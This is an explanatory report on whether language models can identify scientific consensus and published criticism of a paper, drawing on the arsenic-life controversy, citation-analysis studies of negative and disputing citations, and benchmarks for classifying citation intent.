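# Can language models reliably detect scientific consensus and published criticism of a work?

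## What counts as consensus, and what counts as published criticism?

A reader who wants to know how other scientists received a paper may ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for the paper's main criticisms. Answering requires literature beyond the paper itself, including comments, reviews, failed replications, retraction notices and sometimes blog posts. A *published criticism* is an objection that a reader can find in a citable source of this sort.

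The "arsenic life" paper is a good test case because its critics are named in the published record. In December 2010, the journal *Science* published online a study by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues describing GFAJ-1, a bacterium from Mono Lake in California that seemed to build arsenic into its DNA in place of phosphorus, an element that all known life needs. *Arsenic-based life debate continues* (Johnson, 2011) reported that fifteen researchers responded in eight technical comments, which are short peer-reviewed critiques. *Response to Comments on "A Bacterium That Can Grow Using Arsenic Instead of Phosphorus"* (Wolfe-Simon, Blum and colleagues, 2011) addressed the objections one by one and cited the comments behind each, so it comes close to a list of correct answers for testing a model.

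| Objection | Comments the authors cite for it |
|---|---|
| The growth medium contained phosphate impurities | Csabai and Szathmáry; Benner; Borhani; Redfield |
| Arsenate bonds fall apart too quickly in water | Benner; Borhani; Oehler |
| The bacterium may simply be good at scavenging phosphate | Benner; Schoepp-Cothenet and colleagues; Foster |
| The team did not purify the DNA properly | Benner; Redfield |
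| Whole biosynthetic pathways would have to work differently | Benner |
| The statistics and presentation of the data were inadequate | Csabai and Szathmáry |

### Four kinds of critique

The phosphate objection is a *shared critique*, a published objection that several critics raised independently (a later rule covers how to establish independence). Csabai and Szathmáry's statistical complaint is an *isolated critique*, one that only a single critic or group of co-authors raised. An answer that lists both without distinguishing them misleads the reader, even though both are real.

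The label a criticism gets can depend on which sources someone searches. Benner is the only commenter the authors cite on biosynthetic pathways. But Rosemary Redfield, a microbiologist who wrote another of the eight comments, made a very similar point in Scientific American's *From the Shadows to the Spotlight to the Dustbin*, a 2011 blog article: many enzymes process the precursors of DNA, and all of them would have to handle arsenic. The same critic can also appear in several documents. Redfield made the DNA-purification objection in three, first in December 2010 in *my letter to science*, a post on her own blog, then in the formal comment, and again in the 2011 article. The editors of *Science* also counted loosely. When they retracted the paper in July 2025, they credited the purification point to "one of the Technical Comments", although the authors' reply cites two. Retraction Watch's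 *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025) quotes the editors' passage.

A *misattributed critique* is an objection assigned to a real source that does not make it. A model would make this error if it credited the purification point to James Cotner and E. K. Hall, who wrote another of the comments. Both the objection and their comment exist, but the abstract of *Comment on "A Bacterium That Can Grow by Using Arsenic Instead of Phosphorus"* (2011) is about how common low phosphorus content is among environmental bacteria, and the authors' reply does not cite Cotner and Hall on purification.

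An *invented critique* is an objection that the model presents as published although no source makes it. A made-up example is the claim that a critic showed GFAJ-1 to be a mislabelled laboratory strain. Invention is harder to prove than misattribution, which a reader can often check by opening one document, because a failed search shows only that the searcher did not find the objection. Much of the expert criticism of the arsenic paper appeared in blogs, as Redfield noted at the time, so anyone who searched only journals would have wrongly concluded that some real criticisms were invented.

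### Sound objections and published objections

Criticism counts as published whether or not the critics were right. People easily confuse whether an objection is sound with whether anyone has published it, because a persuasive objection feels like one that somebody must have made.

A published objection can be mistaken. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, drop to zero accuracy on planning puzzles past a certain complexity. Lawsen (2025) posted a critical comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, the same month and credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen later called the comment a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder. For example, the first version gave five tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write)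 per puzzle move, but its formulas worked out to ten. One section also assumed that models had to write out every intermediate position, until readers pointed out that in practice they do not.

Yet the same comment contains a sound objection. In River Crossing, one of the puzzles, the solver must ferry pairs of characters across a river under certain constraints. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing on puzzles that can't be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows more generally that a boat that holds *k* people, where *k* is three or less, can ferry at most 2*k* − 1 pairs, which is five for a boat of three. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They added that most models already collapse at three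 pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

A model that lists Lawsen's token arithmetic among the criticisms of *The Illusion of Thinking* is therefore correct about the literature, even though the arithmetic was wrong. The list would be more useful if it included what became of each objection.

The reverse case, a sound objection that nobody has published, matters more for testing models, because current models are good at producing such objections. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. They themselves reviewed 316 mistakes it flagged in 60 published papers and confirmed 263. In one paper, the checker flagged a dataset described as holding 30 million pairs when it holds about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct figure must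 have come from GPT-5's training. Bianchi and colleagues assessed whether each mistake was real, but not whether anyone had already pointed it out.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review the papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 in a June 2026 run, caught 71. Because the errors were new, there was no published criticism of them for the systems to draw on.

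A model's ability to find flaws in a paper becomes a hazard when the question is what critics have written. The model can find a real flaw and report that "critics have argued" the point, even if no critic has published it. A reader who checks only whether the objection makes sense will not catch the false attribution.

### Scientific consensus

A *scientific consensus* is a position that the great majority of relevant experts accept, whether or not they state it in print. Philosophers disagree about how large the majority must be, a debate Miller reviews in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Aviezer Tucker holds that any dissent within a community of experts rules out a consensus. Miller answers that a large enough community will probably always contain dissenters, and that a consensus that HIV causes AIDS plainly exists even though a few scientists deny it. This report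 follows Miller in not requiring unanimity.

A consensus concerns a particular claim, and a single paper can give rise to several. Two groups failed to replicate the arsenic result in 2012. *GFAJ-1 is an arsenate-resistant, phosphate-dependent organism*, published that year, reports phosphorus in the bacterium's nucleic acids and no detectable arsenic. Whether *Science* should have retracted the original paper is a separate question. Most of its authors objected to the retraction, while Bruce Alberts, who edited the journal when the paper appeared, told Retraction Watch that journals should retract clearly incorrect papers more often. A model that describes "the consensus on the arsenic paper" does not really answer the question unless it names the claim.

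Most papers on a question can support a claim that most experts don't accept, because a prolific laboratory counts for more in a tally of papers than in a tally of experts. Scientists also rarely write articles to restate what they all accept. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) note that the exact statement one wants to test may not appear in the literature, and that the literature spans several years, while the question may be what scientists think now. They surveyed scientists directly instead, which is one of several methods that a later section compares.

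The weight of evidence is also distinct from consensus. The historian Naomi Oreskes lists marks of a well-supported theory, such as predictive success. Miller points out that a theory held by only a minority of scientists could still be the more credible one by those marks. Scientists can also agree for poor reasons, and Miller's earlier article *When is consensus knowledge based?* mentions a shared bias and a common foe. So a model asked what experts think answers a different question if it weighs the studies and reports its own verdict, even if that verdict is right.

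Finally, the absence of visible dissent proves little. Experts may hide disagreements to protect their reputation or public trust in science, as Miller notes, citing John Beatty. A single paper may also seem uncontested because few people read it or because the searcher looked in the wrong place. Retraction Watch counted 326 citations of the arsenic paper, including the eight technical comments. Someone who picked twenty of these at random would miss all eight comments about 60% of the time.

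### Three ways a model can answer

The errors a model can make depend on which documents it can read while answering. A *closed-book* answer draws only on what the model learned in training, so it can't cover anything published after the training data ends. The model may have learned little about a paper that few people discussed. It also has no document to copy names from, so it can attribute an objection to the wrong critic or make up both the objection and the critic.

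When the user supplies the documents, the model can quote them, and a reader can check its answer against them. The model can still misread a comment or add an objection from memory. It may also omit criticism because the user didn't supply it. Given only the arsenic paper and Benner's comment, a model couldn't learn from them that Redfield also objected to the DNA purification, or judge how widely critics shared the objection.

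A *research agent* is a language model that searches for documents, reads them and writes a report with citations. It can find recent criticism, but it can also miss relevant criticism or pick poor sources, and it summarises what it finds several times. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where errors enter in three open-source research agents, each of which divides the work among several components. They sampled sentences from each component and had GPT-5 mini compare them with the material the component had received. In MS-Agent, the component that summarised one document at a time ran on GPT-5 nano and erred in 0.9% of sentences. The component that wrote chapters from the accumulated notes ran on the larger GPT-5 mini and erred in 61.6%.

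An "error" in that count may be an unsupported claim or merely a missing or incomplete citation. In another of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached the reader. About 31% of those errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation faults. Answering a question about the main criticisms of a paper requires this kind of assembly. An agent may summarise each critic correctly and still attribute a criticism to the wrong person or miscount how many critics made it.

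### Measuring an answer

Researchers score such answers with a few standard measures. To illustrate them, suppose someone lists 100 objections to a paper, and critics have published only 20 of them. A model has to mark the published ones.

| | Published (20) | Not published (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Model marks it "published" | 12 | 4 |
| Model marks it "not published" | 8 | 76 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are correct, here 12 of 16, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of items that should be flagged that the model did flag, here 12 of 20, or 0.60. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67, and is low if either is low. The F1 for the "not published" class is 0.93. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, 0.80, and weights them equally regardless of size.

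The model and the answer key agree on 88 of the 100 items, but a model that marked everything "not published" would agree on 80 without finding a single criticism. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement expected by chance. Given how often the model and the key each use the two labels, chance alone would produce agreement on 70.4% of items, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0; the model that marks everything "not published" scores 0. Kappa can also measure agreement between people. Two annotators who classified 50 sentences for Hirsch and colleagues reached 0.71 before a third settled their differences, and the automatic method reached 0.62 against the settled labels.

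Published studies often don't report both precision and recall for the same set of papers. Litvak measured recall on the planted errors but could not measure precision. In the run that caught 71 errors, GPT-5.5 made 512 review comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were valid. Bianchi and colleagues report a precision of 83.2% and a recall of 60%, but they measured precision on mistakes already present in 60 papers and recall on 90 errors they planted in five of their own papers, so an F1 score computed from the two would not describe performance on any actual set of papers.

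A model that reports criticism reliably should have high recall, meaning it omits little, and high precision, meaning it rarely invents or misattributes criticism. It should also give each critique the right weight, which precision and recall don't measure. For example, a model could list all six objections in the table of arsenic critics, score perfectly on both measures, and still wrongly present the complaint about statistics as the main reason biologists rejected the paper.

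The answer should also stay consistent when someone repeats or rewords the question. For *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent one cybersecurity question to Google's research agent ten times in April 2026. For every pair of reports, they divided the number of web addresses that both cited by the number that at least one cited. The median was just over 1%. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so at that rate two reports would share one or two. The overlap was higher, at 12%, for the people, organisations, products and other named things that the reports mentioned.

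Those figures come from one system and one broad question, and two different pages can support the same claim. Answers to a question about one paper's critics may well be more consistent. Pykälä and Kaski found the most agreement where the set of possible names was small and well known, and eight technical comments in one journal are a small set. However, they did not test the effect of rewording a question.

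## How much criticism of a paper reaches the scholarly record?

A language model can report only criticism that someone has put in writing, even if it never misreads a document. Researchers who study how much of this criticism exists usually start with citations, because papers cite one another in a standard way and a computer can sort millions of citing sentences. They look for *critical citations*, which dispute or find fault with the cited work. In the largest counts, these make up less than 3% of all citations.

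### Negative citations in one journal

Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, studied the 762,355 citations in 15,731 articles published in the *Journal of Immunology* between 1998 and 2007. Immunologists read 15,000 citing sentences and labeled each citation "negative" or "objective". A citation was negative if it reported a failure to replicate earlier results, or a disagreement or inconsistency with earlier results or theory. A Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that estimates the likelier class from the words in a passage, learned from these labels and classified the remaining citations.

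Catalini and colleagues found 18,304 negative citations, or 2.4% of the total. The articles cited 146,891 different papers, and 10,405 of those (7.1%) received at least one negative citation. The true share of papers criticised in print must be higher, because the 7.1% leaves out criticism in every other journal. They also checked 2,860 citations in the mathematics section of *PLOS ONE* by hand and found a similar rate of negative citations, 1.7%.

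Many of these citations are milder than the word "negative" suggests. For example, the experts classified "our findings differ from those of Yan and colleagues" as negative, although it only notes a conflict between two results, without indicating which is wrong. About 84% of the negative citations appeared in results and discussion sections, compared with 42% of the objective ones. This suggests that immunologists dispute findings more often than theories or methods, although the classifier may have missed subtler criticism of methods.

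Negative citations went mostly to prominent papers, and a paper was most likely to receive its first one within a few years of publication. Critics tended to work in the same discipline as the original authors and to be close to them in the co-authorship network, but more than 150 miles away. Catalini and colleagues suggest that criticising a local colleague in print may have social repercussions, and that people who work near each other may give such feedback in person. If so, some well-informed criticism never reaches the scholarly record.

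Citations to the criticised papers fell markedly relative to those of all other papers, but the criticised papers had been more prominent to begin with. Catalini and colleagues therefore matched 7,741 of them with papers of similar age and citation history that had received an objective citation instead. Citations to the two groups then followed similar trends, and a small gap appeared only after eight or more years.

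### Disagreement by field

Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, searched for phrases that suggest disagreement in 145 million citing sentences from nearly five million English-language articles in Elsevier journals. They chose 13 "signal terms", including "controversy", "contradict" and "no consensus", with their variants. They ran each term alone and with each of four sets of "filter terms", which required a word for studies, ideas, methods or results to appear nearby, for a total of 65 searches.

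To validate a search, two of the seven authors independently read about 50 randomly chosen sentences it had returned and judged whether each one expressed scientific disagreement. They agreed 85.5% of the time. Both readers accepted about 95% of the sentences with "no consensus" but only 20% of those from "contrast" alone. Lamers and colleagues kept the 23 searches for which both readers had accepted at least 80% of the sentences. These searches returned 455,625 sentences, or 0.31% of the total.

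| Broad field, 2000–2015 | Citing sentences that signal disagreement |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

Lamers and colleagues trust the ranking of the fields more than the percentages, and the ranking stayed the same when they lowered the threshold to 70%. But a field's vocabulary can distort the ranking somewhat. Political scientists study debates and conflicts, so the searches picked up sentences about party politics. One of the articles with the most apparent disagreement was about classroom debates as a teaching method.

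The searches also count sentences that criticise no paper in particular. For example, an author might write that it remains controversial whether coffee causes cancer and cite several studies without taking a side. Such sentences can still help someone trace a paper's reception, and review articles are the best place to look for them. Nearly a quarter of review articles contained at least one disagreement sentence, compared with 3.5% of all publications.

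### Why estimates run from under 1% to 19%

Lamers and colleagues compare their 0.31% with Catalini's 2.4% and with scite, an index that classifies citations automatically, where an estimated 0.8% of citations are "disputing". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Citing Less Critically*, where the model Gemini 3 Flash labelled 19% of the citations in language-technology papers from 2025 as "contrasting".

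Most of the spread probably comes from what each study counts. Liu and colleagues count a citation as contrasting if it points to a contradictory finding, a competing approach, or a baseline that the new paper improves on. A baseline is an earlier system that researchers compare with their own, and papers in this field routinely include several. Reporting that a new translation system outscores an older one doesn't criticize the paper that introduced the older one.

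Lamers and colleagues instead accepted low recall in exchange for high precision. A sentence such as "Smith overlooked contamination in the samples" contains none of their signal terms, so they would have missed it. Their rate for mathematics and computer science is about 300 times lower than the rate Liu and colleagues found in one branch of computer science. One study used journal papers and the other used conference papers, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

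Someone asking for criticisms of a paper wants the citations that find fault with it, and none of these figures measures exactly their share. Catalini's definition comes closest, but it also includes citations that merely report conflicting results.

### Comments, letters and PubPeer

The most explicit criticism appears in pieces written specifically to criticize a paper, which journals publish as comments, letters to the editor or "matters arising", often with a reply from the original authors. For *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024), Chen, Murray and colleagues collected more than 3,000 of these "critical letters" from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the *Physical Review* journals. A manual check confirmed that most of the recent letters in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* were criticism, although the share in *PNAS* was only 65%.

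As in immunology, critics targeted papers that had attracted attention. The average target was at the 68th percentile of its journal's citation ranking in *PNAS* and the 54th in *Physical Review Letters*, compared with the 50th expected if critics chose at random. Criticised papers were also somewhat more interdisciplinary and novel than others, but much of that difference disappeared when they were compared with equally cited papers.

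Few papers draw as many comments as the arsenic paper's eight. Chen and colleagues' 3,144 letters addressed 2,788 papers, so at least 87% of those papers drew only one. Most objections in this part of the record will therefore look isolated. But the number of letters is a poor measure of how many readers shared an objection, because someone who agrees with a published letter has little reason to write another.

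Lou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* that 0.27% of papers across disciplines have comments on PubPeer, a website where readers can comment on published papers. The share is 5.92% in non-coding RNA research, where fraudulent papers are a serious problem. They inspected 100 papers that had comments but had not been retracted. For 95 of them, the concerns involved manipulated or duplicated images, fabricated data, ethical approval or informed consent. At least in this field, readers would find few objections to a paper's reasoning on PubPeer.

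Replication reports can amount to criticism even when their authors avoid saying so. These reports have been scarce. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* (2017) cites a finding that they made up 1% of the studies in 100 high-impact journals. A single report may also cover many original studies, so its title may not mention the paper a reader is asking about.

### Books, blogs and the humanities

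Citation indexes record comments, letters and replication reports because these are journal articles with reference lists. Blog posts and PubPeer threads usually have no entry of their own, so an index would have missed Rosemary Redfield's blog post on the arsenic paper.

A program that classifies citing sentences may find none in a book review, even if an index lists the review, because reviewers typically name the book once, in the heading, and then discuss it without a citing sentence. Lamers and colleagues' collection contained research articles, short communications and review articles, but no book reviews. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect disagreement in books, at conferences or on social media.

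They also took citations only from the main text, ignoring footnotes and discarding articles that had no citations elsewhere. Historians and many other humanities scholars cite mainly in footnotes, so much of their work could not contribute to the figure of 0.61%, which probably describes the social sciences better than history or literary studies. Yet open opposition is normal in many humanities fields, and much of it appears in books. Lamers and colleagues note that scholars in these fields customarily frame an argument as an attack on earlier ones.

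Finding no critical citations of a scholarly book is therefore almost no evidence that the book was well received. A model that searches only journal articles could miss most of the debate, including the reviews that a historian would read first.

### What happens after criticism

In 2011, Jeannette Banobi and colleagues at the University of Washington examined seven widely cited fisheries papers that other researchers had rebutted. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), they counted 2,982 citations of the seven papers and 323 of the 24 rebuttals. The originals averaged 17 times more citations per year than the rebuttals.

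Only 5% of citations of rebutted papers were critical, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011). Authors who cited a rebuttal were generally neutral about the original paper, while those who cited only the original accepted it uncritically. A few cited a rebuttal as if it supported the original. A language model could repeat this error if it relied on later papers' descriptions of the exchange.

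Chen and colleagues found much the same in a far larger sample than these seven papers from one field. They compared criticised papers with similar papers from the same journals and saw no significant difference in citation growth over the next three years, except for a slight and statistically fragile rise in the more specialised *Physical Review* journals. In the first years after a critical letter appeared, about 10% of the articles citing a criticised paper from the general journals also cited the letter. For the physics journals it was about 15%, and the share declined over time. Researchers who cited the letter tended to work on the topics closest to the original paper. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of those who didn't cite it had never seen the criticism, though they can't rule out that some read it and were unpersuaded.

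The evidence on whether failed replications affect how a paper is cited is less uniform than the evidence on letters. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, followed 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded. The yearly gap did not change significantly after the replication results came out. They also read later citations of 34 of the failed papers, and only 12% of these citations acknowledged the failure.

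Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied 228 papers, all of which had failed to replicate, and compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number predicted from its earlier citation trend. Citations were 14% lower than predicted, about 21 a year instead of 24, and the gap grew over time.

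The two findings are compatible, because a paper can lose some citations and still have more than the papers it is compared with. The methods also have different weaknesses. Coupé and Reed point out in *Do Replications Make a Difference?* that papers that fail to replicate were already on a different citation path from those that succeed, so a comparison that assumes parallel paths is biased. Clark and colleagues avoid this problem by using each paper as its own control. But they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a failed replication from other changes in psychology during those years, such as growing criticism of older research practices.

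Two more studies used the same set of replications, published by the Reproducibility Project: Psychology in 2015, so they do not independently confirm each other. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, found little evidence that citations adjusted. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, estimated a 5% to 9% drop in citations, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and found that fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited its replication. Given the uncertainty, a small decline like the one Clark and colleagues report seems the most plausible reading of the psychology data.

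*Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2025) found that replications published as comments in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2020 had no effect on citations of the original papers, even when a comment identified substantive problems. In a survey for the same study, replicators and original authors often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) estimates that retraction reduces a paper's citations by about 60%, so even retracted papers continue to be cited.

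*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examined the text of 604 articles to see whether later authors changed their minds, which citation totals can't show. The articles cited five psychology studies that large multi-laboratory replications had contradicted. For a famous study on whether facial expressions influence emotion, the share of favourable citations fell from 88% to 78% after the replication, and the share of unfavourable ones rose from none to 7%. For the classic study of "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, the favourable share fell only from 79% to 77%.

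In 2019, only 18% of the articles that cited the ego-depletion study also cited the replication, compared with 41% for the facial-expression study. Across all the cases, Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 articles that cited the original favourably despite also citing the replication, and about half of them gave a reason. A model that inferred the standing of ego depletion from the typical citing sentence would report broad support without mentioning the replication, which it would have to search for directly.

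### What a perfect reader could learn

Someone who read all the literature on another fisheries paper could reconstruct much of the dispute over it. In 2006, Boris Worm and colleagues projected in *Science* that all currently fished species would collapse by 2048. Ten rebuttals followed, three of them by Ray Hilborn. Worm and Hilborn then worked together on a new analysis, which found sustainable harvest rates in seven of ten well-studied ecosystems. This history comes from *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper* (Branch 2013), whose author had written one of the rebuttals.

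Branch read 664 papers that cited the original and found that only 11% mentioned the 2048 projection. Worm's co-authors mentioned it in one of the 55 papers in which they cited their own work. A perfect reader could therefore identify the objections and who made them, avoid counting Hilborn three times, and notice that the disputed claim had faded while the paper remained heavily cited.

The reason the projection faded is harder to determine. Branch suggests that authors who knew of the controversy avoided it. But 40% of the citing papers discussed the link between biodiversity and what ecosystems provide, the original paper's main subject, and their authors had no need to mention fisheries in 2048, whatever they thought of the projection.

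Some criticism is never published, so even a perfect reader could not find it. The survey in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* suggests that researchers quite commonly lose confidence in one of their own published findings but rarely say so publicly. Complaints to journals can stay private for years. In 2019, critics reported 172 papers to the journals that had published them. Where editors acted, their notices appeared on average five years after publication, according to The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers*. Researchers may also just stop using a paper. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen's article said that people in their field normally cite neither the paper nor the rebuttal after a well-founded rebuttal. In a citation index, such a paper looks the same as one that everyone forgot.

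The same ambiguity affects any paper with no visible critics. If each citation had an independent 2.4% chance of being negative, a paper with ten citations would have a 78% chance of receiving no negative ones, whatever its faults. A model that finds no criticism of an obscure paper can report that and list the sources it searched, but it has no grounds for adding that the paper was well received.

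## Can a model recognise a critical citation when it reads one?

To survey a paper's reception, a model has to read every article that cites the paper and recognise any objections to it. Computer scientists have tried to automate this task for more than two decades under the name *citation intent classification*. Citation intent is the reason one paper cites another, for example to give background, credit a method or dispute a claim.

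### From an article to a label

The program first has to find the citation and match it to an entry in the reference list. This takes some work because most articles circulate as PDFs, which often don't mark where a paragraph or reference begins. Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, converted 127 papers about interpreting 3D scans to plain text, rebuilt the sections and paragraphs, and linked each in-text citation to the bibliography. They then had to filter out page markers and scraps of reference lists that the conversion had left in the passages. Karaca and Eravcı (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs*, collected only computer science articles, partly because authors in medicine and the social sciences often cite in footnotes or supplementary paragraphs, where citations are harder for software to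 extract.

Next, the program extracts the *citation context*, which is the sentence that cites the work, with the sentences around it. Researchers disagree about how much to include. The standard benchmarks supply only the citing sentence. Liu and colleagues also gave their model the sentences immediately before and after it. Ding and colleagues collected every paragraph in which one paper cites another, because writers may spread their view of a work over several passages.

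Finally, the program chooses a label from a fixed list, so it can't report anything the list leaves out. Simone Teufel and colleagues published an influential list in 2006. Most of the recent scores come from two later collections of labelled sentences: ACL-ARC, with about 2,000 citations from computational linguistics, and SciCite, with about 11,000 from computer science and medicine.

| Scheme | Labels | Label for criticism? |
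|---|---|---|
| Teufel and colleagues (12) | weakness of the cited work; contrast in goals or methods; contrast in results; contrast unfavourable to the cited work; contrast between two cited works; starting point; use; modification; motivation; similarity; mutual support; neutral | Yes, "weakness" and in part "unfavourable contrast" |
| ACL-ARC (6) | background; motivation; uses; extension; comparison or contrast; future work | No |
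| SciCite (3) | background; method; result comparison | No |

SciCite has no obvious label for a sentence like "Smith overlooked contamination in the samples". The sentence doesn't report using Smith's method or compare results, so an annotator would probably label it "background", the same as "Smith studied contamination in 2004". SciCite also gives sentences that compare results the same label whether the results agree or conflict. A model could therefore score 100% on SciCite without being able to tell "our yields match Smith's" from "our yields contradict Smith's".

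ACL-ARC has much the same problem, because its "comparison or contrast" class mixes disputes with neutral comparisons. In 2020, David Pride and Petr Knoth split that class into similarities, differences and disagreement. Low scores on these benchmarks are just as hard to interpret, because a model loses points for confusing "uses" with "extension", which doesn't matter to someone looking for criticism.

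### Scores on the two benchmarks

Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, tested twelve open models, which anyone can download and run. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, performed best. The researchers first tried prompting, which gives a model only instructions and at most ten examples per label, and then fine-tuning, which trains it further on thousands of labelled sentences.

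With prompting, Qwen2.5-14B reached an F1 of 78.3% on SciCite in a compressed version and 80.4% in a more precise one. Its best prompted score on ACL-ARC was 61.7% or 64.9%, depending on which of the paper's comparisons one uses. The figure given in later work is 63.7%. Fine-tuning raised the scores to 86.8% on SciCite and 68.5% on ACL-ARC.

Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, asked what a model needs to see in order to choose a label. They tested eight open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters with the citing sentence, with the sentence plus the abstracts and author lists of both papers, with the abstracts alone, and with the author lists alone. These are the macro-F1 scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, when the prompt contained no worked examples:

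| What the model saw | ACL-ARC | SciCite |
|---|---|---|
| Citing sentence | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Citing sentence, abstracts and authors | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Abstracts only | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Authors only | 0.15 | 0.35 |

In all eight models and on both benchmarks, the better prompt with the citing sentence outperformed the better prompt without it. This is a problem for any research agent that can open only the abstract of a paywalled citing article. The agent can see that one paper cites another and may guess why from the topics, but the guess will often be wrong.

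Bezerra and Amancio also fine-tuned two *encoders*, much smaller models that turn a sentence into numbers a classifier can use to categorise it. The better one scored 0.70 on ACL-ARC and 0.85 on SciCite, compared with 0.62 and 0.76 for the best prompts. The ACL-ARC comparison used only 92 sentences, and five training runs of the same encoder scored from 0.64 to 0.76. Even the weakest run beat the best prompt, though. Models that reasoned before answering were much slower and no more accurate.

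When gpt-oss-20b classified ACL-ARC sentences that belonged under "comparison or contrast", 43 of its 80 answers were "background". Those answers came from only 20 sentences, each tested with four versions of the prompt, and nobody reported how many of the 20 were critical. Still, this kind of error would hide criticism by making a disputed claim look like a routine mention.

Accuracy also depended on where the citation appeared in an article. When Bezerra and Amancio pooled the eight models' answers on ACL-ARC, accuracy was 56% in introductions and 27% in the section where it was lowest. At least in immunology, negative citations cluster in results and discussion sections rather than introductions.

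### Tests that include a label for criticism

Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-Max, a larger Alibaba model, label passages as critique, adoption, benchmark or neutral. A passage could receive more than one label. The "benchmark" label separates routine comparisons with earlier systems from criticism.

The first author read 150 passages to check the labels. Qwen3-Max had a precision of 0.891 and a recall of 0.976 for critique, which implies that it found 41 of the 42 critical passages and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 108. This is the best published evidence that a language model can recognise criticism in a citing passage.

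Only one person labelled the passages, working from the same instructions as the model. So the test shows only that Qwen3-Max can apply a definition roughly as one of its authors would, which is easier than matching a stranger's judgement. When the same model labelled SciCite sentences, its Cohen's kappa against the benchmark's labels was about 0.5. Ding and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to SciCite's single sentences and different subjects.

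Ding and colleagues describe the sample as random, but Qwen3-Max marked 46 of its 150 passages (31%) as critique, compared with 723 of the 8,260 claims (9%) in the full collection. A random sample would almost never differ that much. If this one contained unusually clear criticism, the scores would overstate how well the model recognises criticism in general.

Liu and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash's labels with the majority vote of three annotators and found a kappa of 0.60. That is respectable agreement, but their "contrasting" label is so broad that the figure doesn't measure the recognition of criticism alone. They also had Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash label citing sentences that language models had written. Depending on which model had written the sentences, Gemini marked 11% to 17% of them as contrasting, and DeepSeek marked 5% to 10%. An estimate of how common disagreement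 is can therefore nearly double depending on which model does the labelling.

Karaca and Eravcı tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 on 2,650 sentences from Turkish computer science articles, using the five labels of the Web of Science citation index, which include "Support" and "Differ". Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both labelled 88.4% correctly. But the models struggled with "Differ", and because most of the sentences were background, a model could label most of them correctly while missing much of the disagreement.

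One revision to the wording of the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 85%. The models sometimes gave different labels when the same prompt and sentence were run again. The human annotators disagreed over "Support" and "Differ", even though these labels are opposites. Karaca and Eravcı showed annotators suggestions from GPT and Gemini models to settle unclear cases. This probably inflated the agreement between the models and the final labels.

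No published test seems to measure how well the strongest models of late 2026 recognise critical citations, partly because researchers often prefer open models for this work. Bezerra and Amancio left out closed models because their providers can change them without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. The score of 0.62 for a prompted 20-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor guide to what a leading model can do. GPT-5.5 caught most of the errors that Litvak planted, and noticing that a writer is alleging an error should usually be easier than finding the error.

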